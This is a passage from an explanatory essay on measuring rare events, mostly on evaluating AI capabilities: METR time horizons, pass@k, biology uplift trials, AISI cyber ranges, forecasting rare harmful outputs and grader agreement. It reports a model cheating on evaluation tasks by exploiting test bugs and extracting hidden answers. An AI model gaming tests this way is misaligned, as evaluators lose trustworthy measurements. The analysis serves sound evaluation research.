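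The simulation from the forecaster's dilemma shows what changing the cut-off can do. The consensus forecast is 0. The first forecaster has information that explains a third of the variance in outcomes and reports it honestly. The second has the same information but overreacts, tripling every forecast. The third has information that explains two thirds of the variance and reports it honestly. A forecaster is counted as having called a high outcome if both the forecast and the outcome exceed the cut-off.

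| | Honest, knows a third | Overreacts, knows a third | Honest, knows two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Share called, top half of outcomes | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Share called, top 20% | 22% | 64% | 55% |
| Share called, top 5% | 2.5% | 61% | 30% |
| Share called, top 1% | 0.2% | 59% | 14% |
| Share of "top 5%" forecasts that came true | 58% | 18% | 68% |

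Someone who repeated the consensus every time would have a mean squared error of 1.00, half that of the forecaster who overreacts. But the forecaster who overreacts calls far more of the top 5% than either honest forecaster.

If two forecasters have equal information and one overreacts by tripling each forecast, the one who overreacts calls at least as many of the high outcomes at any cut-off, because tripling a forecast that has passed the cut-off only moves it further past. When the overreacting forecaster is compared with a better-informed one, the order depends on the cut-off. The better-informed forecaster calls more of the high outcomes when the cut-off is at the middle of the distribution, but the one who overreacts calls more when it is at the top 20% or beyond. Denrell and Fang's finding should therefore be most reliable for outcomes that are truly rare, and a 20% surprise may not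 have been rare for every quantity in the survey.

Whether economists who call extremes have good or poor records also depends on who is in the panel. Their records will tend to be poor if the panel's economists differ mainly in how strongly they react, and good if they differ mainly in what they know. The correlation of 0.53 suggests that, among these economists in these years, differences in reaction were larger than differences in knowledge.

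### Replies and rival explanations

The critic on Daily Speculations objects that three years of data is too little and that the study used old data. The first objection has some merit, because half-yearly surveys between those dates give at most seven rounds. One surprise in the economy also affects every economist's forecast in the same round, so there must be few independent extremes.

The critic also argues that the correlation arises by chance, since people who often forecast far from the average will have larger errors. Denrell and Fang could accept most of this, because it is close to their own explanation. But it weakens their subtitle's claim that success is a signal of "poor judgment". Forecasters may exaggerate on purpose. In *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, Mitchell and Pearce (2004) had already used the *Wall Street Journal* panel to investigate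 whether professionals have incentives to make more extreme forecasts than accuracy would justify. An economist who gains more from one famous success than from years of small errors may have excellent judgment and still publish inaccurate forecasts.

Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* quotes Denrell going further, saying that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke. This can be true if we know only about the successes. In the table, the forecaster who overreacts is about twice as likely as the better-informed one to call any given outcome in the top 5%. If the two types are equally common, one success makes overreaction about twice as likely as better information, and two independent successes make it about four times as likely.

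Counting the failed calls reverses this conclusion. Out of 1,000 forecasts, the forecaster who overreacts predicts a top-5% outcome about 171 times and is right 31 times, while the better-informed one predicts it 22 times and is right 15 times. Denrell and Fang's measure, as the critic quotes it, is a hit rate, which counts only cases in which the outcome was extreme and so leaves out the failed calls. The study gives no reason to distrust an economist whose bold forecasts mostly came true.

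Nouriel Roubini became famous for warning in 2006 of the coming American housing crash and recession. Keohane lists three of his later predictions that failed. In one, from March 2009, Roubini said the S&P 500 would fall below 600 that year, but it ended the year above 1,115. Keohane chose those failures to make a point, though, just as Roubini's admirers chose the success. A fair test would need every forecast he published over a period fixed in advance, scored against what other economists were saying at the time.

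## Test an AI system for a capability it rarely shows

Whether a system has a capability is harder to observe than whether a tornado crossed a district, because an evaluator sees only attempts, and a capable system may still fail most of them. The event to detect is therefore a success rate at or above a stated level. Before the test starts, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a success, how often the system must succeed and how many tries it gets.

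### What counts as a success

METR, a research organisation, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a system is expected to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

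METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on these tasks in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR obtained three very different time horizons from the same set of attempts.

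| Scoring of attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The standard rule measures whether the system did the work as set. It may understate what the system could do, since some of the attempts that ended in cheating might have succeeded honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with long tasks it never did, although breaking into a hidden test suite is itself a skill that worries security evaluators. Discarding the attempts biases the result if a system cheats mostly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts are then the easier ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

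METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. An evaluator in this position should publish the result under each rule and, where possible, repair the faulty tasks and run them again. METR had already changed or removed some tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to exploit in Time Horizon 1.1, the version of the suite released in January (METR, 2026). The evaluator should also report the wording of the instructions, which can affect how often a model cheats.

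### How often it must succeed

To find a time horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's results. If h is the 50% time horizon and t is the length of a task, the chance of success is

1 / [1 + (t/h)^b],

where b controls how fast success declines as tasks get longer. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. On its original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.58, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The other rows below extend the same curve.

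| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |
| 10% | About 200 hours |

Only the middle rows of this table are of much use. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, a flawless system would succeed 98% of the time and would have no 99% horizon. METR also warns that its current suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 10% row would matter to someone worried about rare but dangerous successes, but it is extrapolated from the curve, not measured on 200-hour tasks. An evaluator would have to test the system on tasks that long to learn whether it sometimes completes them.

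The figures for the best systems are also imprecise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of about 4.9 hours on the newer suite, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. METR estimated about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for setting an upper limit. The newer suite has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. In METR's November capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

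Two reanalyses from late 2026 suggest which uses of the curve are safe. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the curve for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

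Success rates on a company's own work are lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. The odds of success fall by a little over a third from the shorter tasks to the longer ones, about as steeply as on the Opus 4.5 curve. But these averages depend on the mix of work, as with the two islands earlier. Broken down by type of task, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

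In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to account for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. He argues that benchmark horizons are misleading because they are 33 to 41 times longer. But those longer horizons are extrapolated from a general capability index, and some of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the problem. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. His figures are still a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that an employer can hand over.

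### How many tries

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At a 1% chance of success per try, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. The right number of tries, k, depends on who would use the capability. Someone guessing at a software exploit can see at once whether it worked and try again for a few cents. An intruder whose first failure alerts the defenders gets only one try, and a novice in a laboratory may need weeks to find out that a step went wrong.

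Machine-learning papers call this measure pass@k. With c successes in n attempts, an evaluator can estimate it by taking every possible set of k attempts and counting the share with at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 3 successes in 10 attempts and k = 5, this gives 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 into the first formula gives 83%, which on average is too low because that formula flattens as p rises.

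Repeated tries help less when the system always fails at the same tasks. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent succeeds half the time on the mixed third, it completes half of all the tasks on the first try and 66% within six tries. If it succeeded half the time on every task, it would complete 98% within six. METR runs each task six times, so the tasks the agent failed every time can include some that it would occasionally complete. An agent with a 5% chance of completing a task would fail all six runs about three times in four.

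### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Multiple-choice tests of dangerous knowledge give some credit for guessing. If g is the chance of guessing right, the corrected score is

(score − g)/(1 − g).

With four options, g is 25%, so a score of 30% becomes 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%. The reasoning is the same as for Peirce's two witnesses. A system that knows a share i of the answers and guesses the rest scores i + (1 − i)g, and solving for i gives the formula.

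The correction also widens the uncertainty. For 30 correct answers out of 100, the 95% interval is about 22% to 40%, which becomes −4% to 19% after correction. A guesser would get 30 or more right about 15% of the time. Partial knowledge also raises the score, even after correction. A system that can always rule out two of the four options, but can't choose between the other two, will score 50% raw and 33% corrected without being sure of any answer.

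The value of g has to match the test. If a question has five statements and the answer can be any non-empty combination of them, there are 31 possible answers and a blind guess is right about 3% of the time. If the evaluator counts the best of ten tries on a four-option question, a guesser gets it right 94% of the time, so a score of 94% would be no evidence of the capability.

### When the rival is a person with a search engine

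Nobody completes a laboratory procedure by guessing, so the useful comparison is with what people could do without the AI system, which requires a control group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models. Both groups could use the internet but had no human guidance. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that represent the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The language models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

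The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with the models cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by two and a half.

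The trial does exclude the large effect that Hong and colleagues assumed when they chose the sample size, a rise in the success rate from 18.8% without language models to 40.4% with them. Four successes in 77 give a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 13%, which rules out a rate near 40% for these novices, models and tasks. But success was so rare that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models made no difference.

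A lower event threshold gives more successes to compare. In cell culture, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Participants with language models were also further ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues monitored. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added a statistical model that pooled the tasks. They estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the evidence for it comes mostly from steps far less dangerous than producing a virus, such as keeping cells alive.

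The evaluators also lowered one success threshold, the amount of virus required, from 100 billion to 20 billion genome copies per millilitre, because the original amount had proved unrealistic with the materials supplied. They did this after the laboratory work but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used language models, so the change couldn't have been chosen to favour either group.

The results were very different for tasks on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with a language model. It describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. Both this result and the laboratory trial's could be right. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, and that text conveys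 manual skills poorly. Participants in both of their groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. They also warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer models or more practised users.

### No successes, or only a few

If a system fails in all n attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still plausible |
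|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

One hundred failures are therefore still consistent with a success rate of 3%, and at that rate someone with 100 tries would almost certainly succeed. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts if none succeed, or about 4,700 if one does. The attempts must also resemble those that users would make, because 3,000 runs of one badly worded prompt are little evidence of how often other prompts would succeed.

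A single genuine success proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes, but no number of failures proves that it can't. This matters when interpreting results from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether AI systems can carry out cyberattacks. One of its tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on an undefended corporate network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

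AISI first reported on Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* quotes AISI as saying that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. In later AISI tests, a newer checkpoint of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

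The older checkpoint succeeded in 3 of ten attempts and the newer one in 6. If both had the same success rate, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test. The 95% intervals for the success rates are 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and 26% to 88% for the newer one. With ten attempts each, the newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for the difference to meet the usual standard of significance. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

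The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI concludes that later versions of one model can meaningfully change estimates of capability. The Cooling Tower result supports this better than the change from 3 to 6, because it shows that a system can now complete that attack. It doesn't prove that the older checkpoint couldn't. Even if that checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, comparing the two would give a p-value of 0.21.

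### From a small test to a large deployment

A company may test a model on 1,000 queries and then let users send billions. Even if all 1,000 answers are clean, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or 300 failures in 100,000 queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from a small test by replacing the yes-or-no result of each query with a probability.

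A query's elicitation probability is the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer might still have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful one. The evaluator can calculate the probability of a specific harmful sentence from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. For broader behaviours, the evaluator has to sample many answers to each query, which takes much more computation.

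The next step is to see how the worst queries get worse as their number grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory suggests that for large n,

−ln Q(n) = A/n^d,

with constants A and d that depend on the model and the behaviour. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. Then −ln Q falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is three quarters of its former value. If each further tenfold increase in n has the same effect, −ln Q falls to 5.2 at 10,000 queries and 3.9 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour. Jones and colleagues fit the line through the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

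The experiments used queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries. The simulated deployments had 10,000 to 90,000 queries for forecasts of the worst query, and 10,000 to 500,000 for forecasts of the chance of at least one harmful answer. The table compares the forecasting method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the queries. An error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

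| | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts of the worst query that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. In absolute terms the errors averaged less than 0.02, so the worst misses must mostly concern tiny probabilities. These still matter at scale, because 100,000 queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

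Jones and colleagues never tested a forecast on a real deployment of millions of queries. All their test queries came from the same source as the simulated deployment, whereas real attackers change their approach when it fails. Like the extrapolation from moderate storms to severe ones, the method also assumes that the most extreme cases follow the pattern of less extreme ones. It is a better guide than a count of zero failures, but a developer who must keep the risk below a limit should leave a margin much larger than a factor of ten.

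### When the graders disagree

A grader, increasingly another language model, decides whether each transcript shows the behaviour. For a rare behaviour, the grader's mistakes can outnumber the real cases. A grader that marks 1% of failed attempts as successes has a 63% chance of reporting at least one success in 100 failed attempts.

Suppose that two graders read the same 1,000 transcripts.

| | Second grader flags | Second grader doesn't flag |
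|---|---|---|
| First grader flags | 10 | 15 |
| First grader doesn't flag | 15 | 960 |

They agree on 970 transcripts, or 97%. But two graders who each flagged 25 transcripts at random would agree on 95.1%. Cohen's kappa, the same formula as the Heidke score, rescales the agreement so that random flagging earns zero:

(0.97 − 0.95125)/(1 − 0.95125) = 0.38.

The reason is easy to see in the table. When either grader flags a transcript, the other agrees only 40% of the time.

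Critics of kappa object that it falls as the behaviour becomes rarer, even if the graders are just as good. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of real cases, wrongly flag 2% of the rest and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa is 0.63 if half of the transcripts show the behaviour, but only 0.22 if 1% do. An evaluator who compares kappa across behaviours, or holds every test to a fixed standard such as 0.6, would therefore mistake the behaviour's rarity for poor grading.

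The objection is correct, but a low kappa still gives a useful warning. At 1%, about 71% of each grader's flags are false, so one grader's flags are not reliable on their own. The usual alternatives to kappa don't reveal this problem. Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently, and its supporters recommend it for rare categories. It is 0.97 for the two graders in the table, but it would also be 0.95 for the pair who each flagged 25 transcripts at random. The safest report includes the four counts, kappa, and the share of flags on which the graders agreed.

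Agreement between graders also can't show how many cases both missed. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag attempts that may involve cheating, and several people then review them. The review removes false alarms but can't find cheating that was never flagged. If all 40 flagged transcripts in the table were real cases and the graders missed cases independently, the likely total would be 25 × 25/10, or about 62, including about 22 that neither grader found. Two graders built on the same language model will tend to miss the same cases, and the true number would then be higher.

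Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts is a more direct check. If reviewers read 100 of the 960 and find no real cases, the rest could still contain about 27, so for a behaviour this rare they may need to read most of the transcripts.

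## Compare an AI system with a human population

Some tests of AI systems base their threshold on people's scores, as in "better than 90% of experts". This is a relative threshold, like the 95th percentile of local rainfall. The phrase specifies the percentile but not who counts as an expert or under what conditions they took the test.

Suppose professionals' scores on a test follow a bell curve, and an AI system scores 1.5 standard deviations above their average. Suppose also that specialists average one standard deviation higher than professionals in general, with the same spread.

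| Comparison group | Group average, relative to all professionals | Share of the group that the system beats |
|---|---|---|
| Students | −1 | 99% |
| All professionals | 0 | 93% |
| Specialists | +1 | 69% |
| Leading specialists | +2 | 31% |

The system's score is the same in every row, so a developer could truthfully publish any of the four figures. The right comparison group depends on the decision. The 93% figure is irrelevant if the worry is that a team could use the system in place of a specialist it can't recruit.

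The system's percentile is also affected by chance in the human scores, which is greater when each person takes a short test only once. Suppose chance accounts for half of the variance in the human scores, while the evaluator averages the system's score over many runs. A system more able than 93% of professionals would then score higher than only 86% of them.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a multiple-choice test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions, many of which include images, cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) treats a score as notable if it reaches 22.1%, the average score of the experts who took the test.

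| | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Experts, average | 22.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% |

All four models scored at least twice the experts' average, so this threshold no longer distinguishes between them. The model and expert scores aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 5, including one without safeguards, and reported the highest score. This hardly matters when the gap is 37 points, but it could decide a close comparison.

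A claim about percentiles requires the individual scores, or at least their spread as well as their average. If the experts' scores were roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 10 points, Sonnet 5 would beat about 99% of them. With a standard deviation of 15 points, it would beat about 94%.

The human baseline also has to come from the same questions the AI system answered. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) evaluates an AI model called Beam without the 172 of 279 VCT questions that require images. Experts averaged 21.1% on the remaining 107. The difference from 22.1% is small, but finding that out required recalculating the average. The report also describes the VCT as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. The novice trial in the previous section is a reason to take that limit seriously.

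Even with every score published, a small group of experts gives an imprecise percentile. If a system beats 34 of 36 experts, the share is 94%, but the 95% interval runs from about 81% to 99%, so nearly one expert in five could be better than the system. With the same 94% share, an evaluator would need about 180 experts before the interval excluded 90% and supported a claim of "better than 90% of experts". The interval is also valid only if the 36 are a random sample of experts. If they are volunteers, or colleagues of the people who wrote the questions, a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't remove the bias.

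### The 75th percentile and the best of 57

In another test in the Opus 5 card, Dyno Therapeutics supplies RNA sequences with measured scores but doesn't say what the scores measure. The person or model must predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that score highly. Since 2018, Dyno has given the task to 57 people from what Anthropic calls the leading edge of the US labour market in machine learning and biology. People had at most two to three hours. Models had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to a million tokens, and each made eight attempts.

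Anthropic compared a model's mean result with two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the 57 people's results and the best person's result. Opus 5 passed the first on both prediction and design. Anthropic does not report that the model's mean passed the second, although it summarises the result as "matching top US labor-market performers". Passing the first threshold supports a weaker claim, that the model is better than about three quarters of a strong group. That figure is approximate, because the 75th percentile of 57 people could plausibly be anywhere from the 63rd to the 85th percentile of the population they came from.

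The best person's score is a poor threshold for comparing one test with another because it tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 57 people scores on average 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 scores 3.0 above. A system that scored 2.5 above would usually beat the best of 57 but lose to the best of 500. Beating all 57 would show only that a system was above about the 95th percentile.

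More attempts also give a model more chances to beat the top person. Anthropic notes that one of Opus 5's attempts did so at predicting the best sequences. If a model were no better than the 57 people and its scores varied as much as theirs, a single attempt would beat all of them 1.7% of the time, and at least one of eight attempts would do so 12% of the time. Anthropic avoided this advantage by using the mean for its formal thresholds.

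In a second version of the task, each model received eight graded reports from earlier attempts, 24 hours of tool use and twice as many tokens. Anthropic leaves human scores out of that comparison because no person had the same help.

A high rank on a two-hour task may be a poor guide to performance on longer work. Anthropic also gave models 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5, which had done about as well as Mythos 5 on the RNA task, attempted the design task twice. In one run it gave up on avoiding the similar protein and then produced 17 unranked designs, and in the other it produced none. Three runs are very few, and the Opus 5 runs used an early version of the model, but Anthropic cites these results among its reasons for judging Opus 5 less capable than Mythos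 5 of helping with novel biological weapons.

Opus 5 exceeded the thresholds for top human performance on all but two tasks in Anthropic's automated suite of AI research tests. Anthropic still judged that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. It based this judgment mainly on its staff's daily use of the model, and no longer relies on the suite for it.

### Better than the 90th percentile at everything

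Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) often combine many percentile thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked its panel about a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

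Requiring the 90th percentile in every occupation can set a much higher bar than requiring it in a typical one. Suppose there are 400 such occupations, and the system's standing across them follows a bell curve centered m standard deviations above the average professional, with a standard deviation of 1 in the same units. The table gives the m the system needs, where "every occupation" means an even chance of passing in all 400.

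| Percentile to beat | In a typical occupation | In 95% of occupations | In every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 90th | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| 99th | 2.3 | 4.0 | 5.2 |

Raising the required percentile from the 50th to the 90th adds 1.3 standard deviations to the m a system needs, while requiring it to meet the standard in every occupation instead of a typical one adds 2.9. A system that beats the average professional in every occupation needs about the same m as one that beats the 90th percentile in 95% of them. A system with an even chance of beating the 90th percentile in every occupation would outperform all but about one in 75,000 professionals in a typical occupation.

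The result depends on how much the system's standing varies between occupations. If it varied by less than about 0.44 standard deviations, the percentile would matter more than the word "every". Current systems seem very uneven. As the previous section described, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of one kind of research task and 25% of another.

The allowance for 10% of tasks helps less than it might seem to. If each of the 400 occupations has 20 tasks, the system may fall short on two in each. A system that beat the 90th-percentile professional on 98% of all tasks, with its failures scattered at random, would still have only about a 6% chance of qualifying in every occupation. It would have no chance if the failures were concentrated in a few occupations.

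Two details of the definition are well chosen. It uses people's performance in 2025, so professionals who improve by using AI don't raise the standard AI has to meet. It also has a cost limit, which excludes systems that could do the work only at a price nobody would pay. But the 2025 standard requires measurements of performance in every occupation, which probably don't exist. The institute instead asked when more than half of its panel would agree that AGI exists, so the event is a majority opinion about whether the definition has been met.

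A footnote to the institute's post words the definition differently, describing AGI as outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This version requires a higher percentile but less coverage, because a system could fail at whole occupations and still do most tasks better than anyone. Someone scoring the forecasts, as discussed in the next section, has to know which version the panel answered.

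### Twice as fast as when?

A threshold can also compare AI progress with its own past. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks calls for stronger precautions if AI starts to speed up AI research dramatically. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways to reach this threshold. One is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has two parts:

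- Anthropic observes or expects twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The comparison is with both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

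Doubling means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies them by 9 × 9, or 81. The wording of version 3.0 could also be read to mean that researchers become twice as productive, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. Gains in productivity and in the pace of progress can differ greatly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, at a time when METR put the pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate.

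In July, Anthropic reported seeing no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". It cited internal measures, only partly published, and its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index, above the earlier trend but indistinguishable from Mythos 5, at 161.3. The second Anthropic *System Card* (2026), for Claude Opus 5.5 in September, reached the same conclusion and described external testing as consistent with it. METR (2026), which did some of that testing, examined whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, but stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

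In November METR published a longer investigation using internal data from Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's broader estimate was about double the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with much uncertainty. It cautioned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index may exaggerate progress because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

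The caution about slow growth bears directly on the threshold. The table uses an invented index that now rises by 19 points a year. The earlier rates are also invented, except the one in the middle row, which is set to match METR's ratio.

| Reference period | Points a year then | Present pace as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 2018–2024 | 8 | 2.4 |
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 10 | 1.9 |
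| Fastest extended period without significant AI help | 13 | 1.5 |

With the same progress today, the first row is past the threshold and the last is well short of it. Version 3.0 of the policy described compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.4 requires a doubling of the fastest extended rate. That rate can't be slower than the average of the years it is chosen from, so the newer wording is at least as demanding. A recent reference period can make the ratio too low, because if AI was already speeding up research in 2025, the baseline includes some of that effect.

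We cannot tell from METR's figures whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The interval includes 2, and March 2024 to October 2025 may not be the fastest extended period. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would account for a pace of about 1.7, which is below the "AI-attributable 2×" described in the system cards. But under the policy, AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling, and that doubling can be one Anthropic has observed or one it expects.

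*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the report and the policy together as showing that the threshold "has already been crossed". Her reading is reasonable if one expects the acceleration to continue, but harder to defend as a claim about what METR measured. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a reply from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised a company report on where it stands against the policy. To be useful, that report would have to state the reference period and the rate of progress during it.

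The choice of models also affects the ratio. The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it included models Anthropic hasn't released. A test that uses only released models can therefore detect progress late.

### What to report about the people

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists what evaluators should report about a human baseline: the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the testing conditions (including what resources people could use), and any differences from the test the AI took. Evaluators should also justify summarising the human scores by anything other than the mean or the statistic used for the model.

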